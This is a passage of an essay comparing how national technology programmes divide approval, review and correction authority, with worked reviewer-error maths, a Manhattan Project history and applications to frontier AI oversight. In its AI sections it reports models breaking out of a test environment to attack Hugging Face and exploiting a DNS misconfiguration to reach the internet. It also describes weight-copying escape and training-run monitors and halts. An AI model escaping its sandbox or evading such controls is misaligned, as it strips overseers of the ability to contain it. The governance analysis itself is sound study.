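# Concentrated authority in national technology programmes and its bearing on frontier AI

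## Approval, review and correction in a national technology programme

A national technology programme is a sustained effort in which a government directs, or largely pays for, the development of a technology it regards as vital to security or public health. The United States used such programmes to build the atomic bomb, reach the Moon and hurry Covid-19 vaccines into use. Any such programme has to settle who may approve a step, who must review it beforehand, and who can stop it if it proves to be a mistake. Some programmes gave nearly all of that power to one office or one person, while others split it among bodies that could obstruct one another.

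Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the question in late 2026, because private companies build the most capable systems and governments have begun to intervene in their decisions. In June the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited a release to a few partners at the White House's request, according to The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026). In November experts convened by California's governor recommended giving state officials the power to shut down a dangerous model immediately, CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

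### Three kinds of authority

Approval authority is the power to allow a step, such as a launch, a reactor permit or the release of an AI model. Review authority is the right to examine a proposed step and report on it, with or without the power to block it. Correction authority is the power to stop, reverse or change a step already under way.

American nuclear safety shows why it matters whether a reviewer can block a decision. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compares the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Department of Energy must let the board into its weapons facilities and respond to its recommendations, but it can reject them. The commission, which oversees commercial power plants, makes binding policy and licenses the plants, so a utility cannot operate one without its approval.

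Authority is concentrated when one person or a small body holds most of these powers. It is distributed when separate bodies hold them and no single body can override the others. Most arrangements mix the two.

### What a training run is

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which nobody writes by hand. Computers adjust the weights step by step during training, and a training run is one continuous period of adjustment. Training runs for the largest models use many thousands of specialised chips. Developers measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. A run usually begins with pre-training, in which the model learns from a vast body of text and other data. Post-training then adapts the model to particular uses, adds safety features or makes it more efficient. Much post-training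 is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the process strengthens behaviour that scores well.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Several companies say they aim to build it, but there is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies.

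*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) separates development, which covers designing, training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards, from deployment, which means releasing a system to certain users or applying it to real tasks. Deployment can be internal, as when a company's staff use a model that no outsider has. The distinction matters for oversight because rules tend to apply to deployment, but some of the danger comes earlier. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control before training ends, for example by copying its own weights to outside computers.

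### One decision, followed through

In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to start a large reinforcement-learning run. Its agents had broken out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming Astra model might reach the level of cyberattack capability OpenAI calls Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested the safeguards in smaller runs.

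The company's managers decide whether to approve such a run. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group judged whether safeguards were sufficient and made recommendations, but management made the final decision, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, sets stricter rules, requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. That requirement appears not to cover the start of a run, which happens during the research stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, comes closer, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier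 reinforcement-learning run. The company concedes that it is still working towards full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk familiar from aviation and nuclear power.

Review is more limited, and most of it is internal. OpenAI's November post states that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review determinations and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal compliance document, applies the company's risk process to models it has deployed externally, and in some cases internally, so that process also starts after the training run has begun.

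Federal officials can require less of AI developers than they could two years ago. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government of plans to train any model above 10^26 FLOP and to disclose the results of safety tests, though it gave officials no power to reject those plans. The Trump administration revoked that order in January 2025. Its own order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before releasing them to other trusted partners. By then the large training runs are mostly over. Developers may also ask during development whether a model falls within the scheme, but the order does not require them to.

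OpenAI has put most of its recent effort into correction. Automated monitors inspect model activity during training, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after a concern arises. Help Net Security reports that, for likely breaches of critical security boundaries, the safety, security and research teams should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, describes a "control room" that can halt further model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop order. OpenAI built the control into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not written its own off switch.

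On 20 September, a model OpenAI was training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then used its power to stop work, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

In this firm, a few managers approve the work, an advisory group and a board committee review it, and several teams can stop it. No outside body in this chain has the right to approve, review or stop the work.

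In Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a government project, a board votes by supermajority before pre-training begins. An audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team carry out the review. Any member of the technical staff can trigger an initial halt, as can the President, but the board makes the final decision on whether training resumes. This concentrates the power to approve and restart training in the board, while giving many people the power to stop it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a different combination, in which a partnership of allied governments and companies would move frontier training runs to a single computing cluster and include several decision-makers in the project.

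People would call both of these "centralised", but the word is too vague to be much use because it could refer to who builds the technology, who permits it, who checks it or who can stop it. Calling a country with many competing developers "decentralised" can also mislead, because each training run may depend on a handful of managers in one building.

### Speed, error detection and accountability

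Three measures allow comparison between programmes as different as a bomb project and a vaccine regulator. One is speed, the time from proposal to decision, so a prompt refusal counts as fast. Speed excludes the time the work itself takes. It also excludes financial costs, such as the estimated 20% that OpenAI's monitoring adds to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

Error detection concerns who finds a mistake and how soon. The time that matters runs from the mistake until it reaches the first person able to recognise it. This interval is usually the hardest to work out afterwards, and the figures organisations publish often measure a related one instead. OpenAI's 35-second figure is counted from the stop order and its 30-minute target for alerts from the moment a concern surfaces, so neither count begins if no monitor flags the fault.

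Who conducts the review also matters. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access. To address this, the governor's experts suggested that the state might assign evaluations to auditors itself, CalMatters reports. They also want companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days.

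Accountability depends on who can demand reasons, remove the decision-maker or reverse the decision. One of these powers can exist without the others, as federal practice in 2026 illustrates. In the spring the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities, although it had no specific legal authority to block the company. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, calling the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime." By July, according to *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* on the Greek site Reporter.gr, a White House official was telling CNBC that the government neither approves nor rejects releases and that companies still decide their timing and scope.

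If the official was right about the formal position, a company that gives way to a request has no ruling to appeal, and the public has no decision to demand reasons for. Secrecy makes this worse. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the new federal process remained confidential. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration had still not published its framework.

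California's shutdown proposal handles the same tension differently. According to UA.News's *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction, and the state's emergency office would have to investigate after every order. The state could then stop a model quickly and give its reasons afterwards, when the order might also be reversed. The proposal is only a recommendation, and the state has no such power today. Nobody knows how a court would handle a dispute about an AI model on a few hours' notice.

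### How far a government can go

Voluntary commitments are the lightest form of oversight and leave approval with the developer. The June 2026 order is voluntary by its own terms, since it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The scheme may feel less voluntary in practice, because Mondaq's *License To Model* describes it as backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

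A legislature can go further by compelling disclosure without giving the state the power of approval. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, according to a summary by the Governor of California (2025). CalMatters, in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026), calls the law a requirement for transparency "rather than regulatory control". The law was a compromise after Governor Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required outside audits and a kill switch.

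Licensing transfers approval to the state, so a step cannot lawfully happen without a permit. Nuclear power works this way. In the AI debate, "licensing" can also refer to auditors, whom California's experts propose to license. This would let the state control who reviews a model without requiring it to approve each training run. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the experts would go further on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, and recommend a power to cap it.

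Contracts give a government influence as a customer or partner. Mondaq describes proposed federal terms that would let officials use the AI tools they buy as they see fit, and the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to keep limits on such use. Partnerships can also give a government information. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that companies could grant officials "targeted visibility" into systems that they use only internally, while the general public would receive minimal or high-level information, partly to avoid intensifying a race between developers. This arrangement might well improve error detection, but it would somewhat reduce public accountability, since outsiders could not judge whether officials had responded sensibly to what they saw.

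A coordinating body leaves the work with many organisations and arranges how they share it. The June order created a modest one, a clearinghouse under the Treasury where government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure divide the search for software flaws and decide which to repair first. It has no authority over training runs. A coordinating body has only the authority its members choose to give it, unless a statute grants it more.

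The most centralised arrangement is a single project, in which one government-run or government-controlled body does all of a country's frontier AI development. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a national project of this kind with today's light-touch approach. They rate the danger of misuse as low under the project and high under the light-touch approach, because a single project can limit who gets access to the technology. They rate the danger of losing control of the AI itself as high under both. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who would prefer an international halt to either course. Still, the comparison is useful because it separates the two dangers. Centralising development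 changes who can misuse a model, but it does not by itself provide anyone who can notice that a training run is going wrong and has the authority to stop it.

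## How the arrangement of reviewers changes speed and error rates

A reviewer can mistakenly let a bad step go ahead (a false approval) or block a good one (a false rejection). Adding a second reviewer usually makes one error rarer and the other more common. Which one becomes rarer depends on whether a step needs approval from both reviewers or only one.

The economists Sah and Stiglitz built a simple model of this in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985), which the *American Economic Review* published in 1986. In their hierarchy, a lower office screens every proposal and forwards those it approves to a higher office, which makes the final decision. A proposal therefore needs both approvals, an arrangement called series approval here. In a polyarchy, their term for a system of independent decision-makers, a proposal that one firm rejects can go to another, and either firm can adopt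 it alone, which is parallel approval. Sah and Stiglitz had planned economies and markets in mind, but the arithmetic applies to any two people who judge the same proposal.

Suppose two reviewers each approve a step with probability p, independently of each other. In series, both must approve, so the step goes ahead with probability p². In parallel, the step is blocked only if both reject it, so it goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)². If p is 0.5, the step goes ahead with probability 0.25 in series and 0.75 in parallel. Series review makes approval less likely for good steps as well as bad ones, so it produces fewer false approvals and more false rejections than parallel review.

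Parallel approval helps unfamiliar ideas survive. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, gives photocopying as an example. Almost all the major office-equipment companies failed to see a market for it, but Xerox did, and one company's approval was enough.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the model to a committee of n members, in which a step goes ahead if at least k of them approve. The probability of approval is

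P(k, n) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly j members approve. Setting k = n gives pⁿ, the series rule, and setting k = 1 gives 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the parallel rule. Majority voting lies between them.

### A worked example

If a reviewer approves 90% of good steps and 20% of bad ones, two such independent reviewers in series, where both must approve, pass 81% of good steps (0.9²) and 4% of bad ones (0.2²). In parallel, where either can approve, they pass 99% of good steps (1 − 0.1²) and 36% of bad ones (1 − 0.8²).

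With three reviewers and a two-of-three rule, a good step passes if all three approve (0.9³ = 0.729) or exactly two do (3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243), so its probability of passing is 0.972. For a bad step, the same calculation gives 0.008 + 0.096 = 0.104.

Choosing between these rules also requires knowing how common bad proposals are and how much loss each kind of mistake causes. Suppose a tenth of proposals are bad, a false rejection causes a loss of 1, and a false approval causes a loss of L. Series approval wrongly rejects 19% of good proposals and wrongly approves 4% of bad ones, so its average loss per proposal is 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 0.04 × L, or 0.171 + 0.004L. The average loss for the other rules is calculated the same way.

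| Rule | Good steps approved | Bad steps approved | Average cost per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.0900 + 0.0200L |
| Two in series | 0.810 | 0.040 | 0.1710 + 0.0040L |
| Two in parallel | 0.990 | 0.360 | 0.0090 + 0.0360L |
| Two of three | 0.972 | 0.104 | 0.0252 + 0.0104L |
| Three in series | 0.729 | 0.008 | 0.2439 + 0.0008L |

Two reviewers in series and two in parallel have the same expected loss when 0.171 + 0.004L = 0.009 + 0.036L, or 0.162 = 0.032L, which gives L of about 5.1. Above that value, series approval has the lower expected loss. Series and two-of-three approval break even when 0.171 + 0.004L = 0.0252 + 0.0104L, or 0.1458 = 0.0064L, which gives L of about 22.8.

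Sah and Stiglitz explain this by looking at the steps for which series and parallel approval give different results, which are those that one reviewer approves and the other rejects. A good step gets this mixed review with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and a bad one with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Because good steps are nine times as common overall, about five good steps get a mixed review for every bad one. Blocking all of them makes sense only if a bad step does more than about five times the damage of losing a good one. With three reviewers, about 23 good steps get two approvals and one objection for every bad one, so blocking those steps makes sense only if a bad step does more than about 23 times the damage of losing a good one.

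The table also shows that two in series is never the best choice if a third reviewer is available and reviewing is free. Two-of-three is better when L is below about 23, and requiring all three to agree is better above that.

The thresholds depend heavily on the share of bad proposals. If half of all proposals are bad, two reviewers in series do better than two in parallel once L exceeds about 0.6, but if only one in a hundred is bad, L has to exceed about 56. Two people who agree completely about how good the reviewers are can still want different rules if they disagree about L, because one fears a disaster and the other fears losing a race.

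### Delay and the power to stop

Suppose each review takes a month and the second reviewer starts when the first has finished. In series, every approved step takes two months, while a step that the first reviewer rejects takes one. Good steps average 1.9 months and bad ones 1.2. In parallel, the review ends as soon as one reviewer approves the step, so good steps average 1.1 months and bad ones 1.8. Reviewing in series therefore mainly delays good steps.

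Sah and Stiglitz suggest treating delay as a loss that applies to every accepted proposal and grows with the number of reviews in the sequence. They mention patent races, where competitors' actions can reduce a project's value while it waits. In the example above, if delaying an approved step by a month does a tenth as much harm as a false rejection, the L at which series and parallel break even rises from about 5.1 to about 6.4.

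Much of this delay is avoidable, because the two reviewers can work at the same time. A committee of two that must be unanimous makes the same errors as two offices in sequence, but answers after one month. It does more work, since both members review every proposal, whereas offices in sequence average 1.83 reviews per proposal. It also saves less time if the members have to confer. Sah argues that coordination almost always introduces delays, and that these are probably more harmful when circumstances are changing quickly.

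Letting any reviewer stop a step produces the same error rates as requiring every reviewer to approve it. If each of two reviewers independently lets a step pass with probability p, the probability that neither stops it is p², the same as when reviewers approve in series. Sah and Stiglitz prove this equivalence for their model, assuming no coordination costs. The equivalence extends to committees. If a step needs k approvals from n reviewers, n − k + 1 objections block it.

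If a reviewer is ill or overworked and gives no verdict, the step goes ahead under a right to stop but is blocked under a requirement to approve.

The equivalence also means that false rejection becomes more likely as more people gain the power to stop the work. Suppose 100 people can each halt a training run, as the technical staff could in Hastings-Woodhouse's design. If each has an independent 1% chance of doing so by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken halt is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A project can tolerate this if it can restart within hours, but probably not if each restart takes weeks.

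### Duplication and shared error

Engineers have long used duplication to make reliable machines out of unreliable parts. The political scientist Martin Landau opened a 1969 article with an emergency landing he had been through, in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate for a rudder problem. Landau wrote that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system". He argued that overlap between government agencies, which reformers tend to attack as waste, could protect the public in a similar way. Jonathan Bendor developed the argument formally in his 1985 book *Parallel Systems* and applied it to public transport in American cities.

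*Redundant Accountability* (2010) found that having more than one body oversee an agency makes unwanted behaviour more likely to be discovered. It can also reduce the agency's information advantage over the people it answers to, though the extra oversight costs money.

Landau's aircraft resembles parallel approval, because it can land if any one of several controls works. Adding reviewers who must all agree guards against the opposite failure, acting when one should not. Larry Heimann later applied this distinction to the space shuttle. A large enough committee can guard against both failures. If eleven reviewers like the one in the example vote by majority, they wrongly reject about 0.03% of good steps and wrongly approve about 1.2% of bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz note that a committee with enough members and a suitable threshold would make perfect decisions, although that much reviewing would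 cost too much in practice.

These figures depend on reviewers making mistakes independently. Suppose two reviewers work in series, and half the time the second copies the first reviewer's decision instead of judging independently. A bad step passes with probability 0.2 when the second reviewer copies and 0.04 when they judge independently. The average is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12, three times the rate for independent reviewers.

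The second reviewer still helps, since a single reviewer would let through 0.20. False rejections also fall, from 0.19 to 0.145, because a reviewer who copies adds fewer objections of any kind. But multiplying 0.2 by 0.2 would badly underestimate the risk.

When all reviewers use the same evidence, there can be a limit to how far adding more of them reduces errors. If one in twenty bad steps has a flaw that does not appear in that evidence, at least 5% of bad steps will pass, whereas five independent reviewers in series would let through only 0.03%. A sixth reviewer who reads the same file will not catch the hidden flaw, but one who runs a different test might.

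Aircraft have the same weakness. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) discusses a DC-10 airliner that lost all of its redundant hydraulic systems at once when debris from an exploding engine cut through them. The systems were meant to be independent, but they ran close enough together for one accident to destroy them all.

The political scientist Scott Sagan took the criticism further in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which warned that adding guards to nuclear facilities after the September 11 attacks might make the facilities less secure. He objected partly because an extra safeguard can introduce a new way for the whole system to fail. In one of his examples, as Institutional Investor retells it, two additional engines make an aircraft less likely to lose all power but add two more that might explode. Similarly, a larger guard force is more likely to include an infiltrator.

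Sagan also argued that people work less carefully when they expect colleagues to catch their mistakes. Suppose a careful reviewer lets through 20% of bad steps. If two reviewers in series rely on each other and each lets through 45%, together they let through 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, so the programme pays two people for the protection one careful reviewer would have given. It may also struggle to hold either of them responsible, since each can point to the other's signature.

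His remaining worry was that safeguards encourage risk-taking. A developer who trusts the reviewers might submit more dangerous proposals. In the worked example, the share of bad proposals would have to rise from 10% to 50% before two independent reviewers in series approved as many bad steps as one reviewer did at 10%. If the reviewers share errors or have become careless, a much smaller increase would cancel the benefit of the second reviewer.

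There is little evidence on how often added safeguards do more harm than good. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows how much Sagan's numbers depend on his assumptions. Sagan supposed that a lone guard was 75% effective and that each additional guard reduced everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is then most effective with two guards, at 84%, and useless with six. Bunn kept the 75% starting point but multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard. Total effectiveness then climbs to about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100%.

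Bunn also pointed out that adding people can make each of them more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and a bigger force might persuade them to stay. More staff also make it possible to require two people for any critical task, which is a literal form of series approval.

No public data showed how strong these effects were, and Bunn recommended measuring them in the mock attacks that plants already had to undergo. Ghaffarzadegan's later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation cannot supply the missing measurements. Sagan's argument rules out treating reviewers like independent machine parts, but it doesn't establish that a programme should have fewer of them.

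### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information, so the person with the right to decide may not be the one who controls the decision.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. The superior chooses the project herself if she succeeds. Otherwise, she usually accepts the subordinate's recommendation, because choosing blindly would be worse. Suppose the superior learns enough in 30% of cases and the subordinate, independently, in 80%. The subordinate then decides in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of cases, even though the superior could overrule any of these decisions.

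A second approval can become a copy of the first when the reviewer relies on the developer's own test results. Such a reviewer has a veto but little basis for using it. If the reviewer lacks independent information half the time and then follows the developer's judgement, the false approval rate is the 0.12 calculated above. Someone who saw two approvals on the organisation chart would expect 0.04. Giving the reviewer the raw evidence and enough time to examine it would help, but a stronger veto would not help much.

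Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority towards subordinates, including overload and urgent decisions. Both are common in a national programme working against a deadline. Having several superiors has the same effect, so making a powerful body answer to many overseers may weaken their control over it.

Giving subordinates more real authority also has benefits, because they show more initiative. A programme director who checks everything may get fewer ideas from her staff, though she loses control of the programme if she checks nothing.

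### What the model leaves out

The worked example assumes identical reviewers, but people vary in ability and a programme cannot fully judge them in advance. Sah compares a society that entrusts authority to its leaders with an investor who hands money to managers of unknown skill. Under simple assumptions, dividing the money among more managers leaves the expected return unchanged and makes the result less volatile. By the same reasoning, concentrated authority should produce both outstanding successes and terrible failures. Sah warns against judging it by famous successes such as Singapore, because most developing countries of the period also had highly centralised governments and most did poorly.

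The example also assumes that each reviewer's error rates stay the same when the rule changes. Sah and Stiglitz show that this can be reasonable if all the reviewers want the same thing, each sees only a favourable or an unfavourable signal, and the signal is usually right whether the step is good or bad. No reviewer then gains by voting against their own signal.

With more detailed evidence, reviewers can adjust how much they demand before approving a proposal. In their earlier paper, Sah and Stiglitz found that reviewers in parallel should generally be stricter than reviewers in series, because nobody will recheck what they approve and other reviewers have already rejected some of the proposals they see. Adjusting standards can reverse which arrangement is better. A larger share of bad proposals favours series approval when error rates are fixed, but in a case Sah and Stiglitz solved with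 adjustable standards and equal stakes, parallel approval did better whenever good proposals were in the minority.

Reviewers may also have different goals. An agency might block a project to protect its budget, or approve it to please a minister. Ting (2003) observes in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* that earlier work on duplicate agencies took their behaviour as given, and so left out competition between them and the temptation to let another agency do the work.

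The model also leaves out learning. A proposal in the model receives a verdict and disappears, but in a real programme its sponsors can fix the fault and try again, so a false rejection does less harm. Reviewers also learn unevenly from their mistakes, because a bad step that goes ahead will often fail visibly, while hardly anyone finds out that a blocked step would have worked. Reviewers who learn only from visible failures will probably grow stricter over time, whether or not the programme needs them to.

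The most serious omission for a dangerous technology is irreversible harm. L is an average loss, which makes sense as a measure if the programme survives its mistakes. If a single false approval could end the programme or do permanent damage, the chance of ever making one matters more. Two independent reviewers in series wrongly approve only 0.4% of all proposals, but over 100 proposals the chance of at least one false approval is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or 33%. Under the two-of-three rule it is about 65%.

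Correction authority changes this calculation. If someone can notice a bad step and reverse it before it does much damage, L is small, and a programme can use a fast approval rule even though it lets more mistakes through. If nobody can reverse the step, the programme must rely almost entirely on reviewers to catch mistakes before approval, and their errors may not be independent.

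## The Manhattan Project, 1942–1946

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Brigadier General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took charge of it on 17 September 1942. The first test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, just under 34 months later, and American aircraft dropped two bombs on Japan that August. People who favour concentrated authority often credit Groves with this speed.

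An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms, when neutrons split them, release enough new neutrons to keep the process going. The two candidates in 1942 were uranium-235 and plutonium, and nobody had produced either in useful quantities. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons inside a reactor, then called a pile.

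The project cost more than $2 billion. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak in 1944, and turnover was so high that some 500,000 worked on it in all, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*.

### Who held which power

Before Groves arrived, a civilian, Vannevar Bush, held most of the authority. He directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid for the uranium research. In June 1942 he set up the S-1 Executive Committee under the chemist James Conant to advise him on it. The physicist Henry Smyth, who had belonged to its predecessor, describes the committee's rules in the official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. The leaders of the competing research groups sat on the committee and decided by majority vote what to recommend on policy and contracts. Only Bush could set policy or commit money, but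 he usually followed their recommendations. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Bush had formal authority and the scientists had much of the real authority.

The Army joined in the summer of 1942 because the programme would soon need factories. On 23 September, the officials who set policy for President Roosevelt created a Military Policy Committee to supervise Groves, who had been appointed six days earlier. Its three members were Bush (with Conant as his alternate), a general and an admiral. Secretary of War Henry Stimson had proposed a larger body. Groves argued for three members because he could keep three people informed and get their advice readily, according to a summary of his memoir in bbnotes' *Book Summaries*.

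A committee that small could decide quickly, but it relied heavily on Groves for information. Bush and Conant understood the science well enough to question him, though Conant was also Groves's technical adviser and so was reviewing decisions he had helped to make. The S-1 Executive Committee met about once a month until May 1943, and once more that September. Its recommendations were still influential while it met, but afterwards the scientists no longer had a standing body that voted on the programme as a whole.

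Most of the people Groves directed worked for contractors. DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, other companies ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California managed the contract for Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico.

Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos and answered to Groves. The Army normally protected secrets by compartmentalisation, telling people only what their own work required. Many of the scientists Oppenheimer was recruiting had seen this obstruct other war research and strongly opposed it. *Manhattan District History, Project Y, The Los Alamos Project* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) describes a compromise in which staff could talk freely inside the laboratory but accepted severe restrictions on outside contact. Oppenheimer, not the post's military commander, took responsibility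 for security policy. Groves and Conant had planned to put the laboratory on a military footing once bomb assembly began, but they dropped the idea when the problems they expected did not arise.

The compromise made it easier to challenge senior people. Richard Feynman, who had just finished his doctorate, recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that Hans Bethe, a far more eminent physicist, used to bring him ideas to argue about. Feynman would tell Bethe he was crazy. Bethe found this useful and made him a group leader.

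### Several routes at once

In May 1942 Conant counted five ways to produce bomb material that seemed about equally likely to work. Three separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, using centrifuges, magnets or diffusion of a gas through porous barriers. The other two made plutonium in piles that used either graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons. Developing all five to the production stage would commit the government to spending about $500 million. Conant and his colleagues feared that dropping the wrong one would cause a serious delay, and they thought Germany might be ahead. In June, Bush and Conant advised Roosevelt that relying on a single method was unsafe.

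By autumn Groves wanted to narrow the choice. On 18 November he appointed a committee to review the whole project from a manufacturer's point of view. Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired it, and the three other active members came from DuPont. They spent two weeks travelling between laboratories in New York, Chicago and Berkeley. The Military Policy Committee included their conclusions in its December report, *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), which is held by the National Security Archive.

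| Method | The Lewis committee's advice | What it contributed by August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Best overall chance; build a full plant for about $150 million | Partly enriched uranium, which the electromagnetic plant enriched further |
| Graphite piles | Possibly the earliest success; build for about $100 million | Plutonium for the test bomb and the Nagasaki bomb |
| Electromagnetic separation | Build only a small plant, for about $10 million | The final enrichment of uranium for the Hiroshima bomb |

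The Lewis committee ranked the electromagnetic method low because it would need at least 22,000 separating units to produce a kilogram of uranium-235 a day. Conant disagreed, arguing that a diffusion plant could deliver nothing until all of it was running, while the electromagnetic method might yield enough for a bomb in 1944. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* recounts that Conant and the committee met on 10 December and agreed on a plant of intermediate size. Roosevelt approved the programme on 28 December.

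The review also led the project to make diffusion its first priority and to bring in experienced industrial firms. The Military Policy Committee had already cut the centrifuge back to limited research. The committee had hoped to narrow the methods to one or two by then, but concluded that it was not yet safe to pursue fewer than three.

Conant was right about the electromagnetic method, although it took until 1945 to produce enough uranium for a bomb. If the Lewis committee's advice had been final, the Hiroshima bomb would probably have come later. Approval was in effect parallel, since a method could survive if one influential person believed in it. This rule suited the circumstances because officials feared losing a race to Germany much more than wasting money on a plant.

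Concentrated authority helped by allowing the project to fund several methods at once, so their sponsors did not have to compete for a budget that would support only one. But Bush, Conant and the scientists had decided to pursue several methods before Groves was appointed. Groves also left out a fourth separation method, thermal diffusion, which the Navy was developing. He adopted it in June 1944, after Oppenheimer pointed out that it could supply slightly enriched uranium to the electromagnetic plant.

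The Lewis committee was not very independent. Groves chose its members, and most of them worked for DuPont, the company he was recruiting to build the piles. He also went ahead before he had proof that a pile would work. He told DuPont to start design and construction one day before the physicist Enrico Fermi's experimental pile in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

### The reactor that shut itself down

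The first Hanford reactor started up in late September 1944, ran for a few hours, gradually lost power, and started again some hours later. Within days, physicists on the site worked out that the cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms as uranium atoms split. The gas absorbed so many neutrons that the reaction stopped, then decayed, allowing the reaction to resume.

The remedy was to load more uranium, which was possible only because DuPont had built more fuel channels than the physicists' design required. Alvin Weinberg, who had worked on the original design under Eugene Wigner, explains in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (2004) that the physicists planned 1,500 channels because they had been told to manage with 200 tons of uranium. More uranium was available by the time DuPont took over, and the company increased the number of channels to 2,004. The official history *The Manhattan Project*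 notes that some scientists had complained that DuPont was too cautious. Wigner also thought the company was needlessly slow.

Accounts differ about who deserves credit for the extra channels. Weinberg had heard that Fermi first suggested them and that George Graves, a DuPont engineer, made the decision. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room* also names Graves, whose colleagues wrote a poem teasing him for insisting on "stuff to spare". Another letter in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* credits Worthington, who required a one-third margin because that was normal practice in chemical engineering. According to that letter, the reactor settled at steady power with about 1,950 channels in use, so it needed nearly all of the margin.

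DuPont's engineers left a margin in the design because they assumed that the physicists might have missed something. That margin allowed them to correct the xenon problem, which nobody at DuPont had predicted and for which nobody had evidence beforehand. Leaving the margin depended on DuPont having enough authority over the design to overrule scientists who knew more nuclear physics than its own engineers did.

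### The gun that would not work

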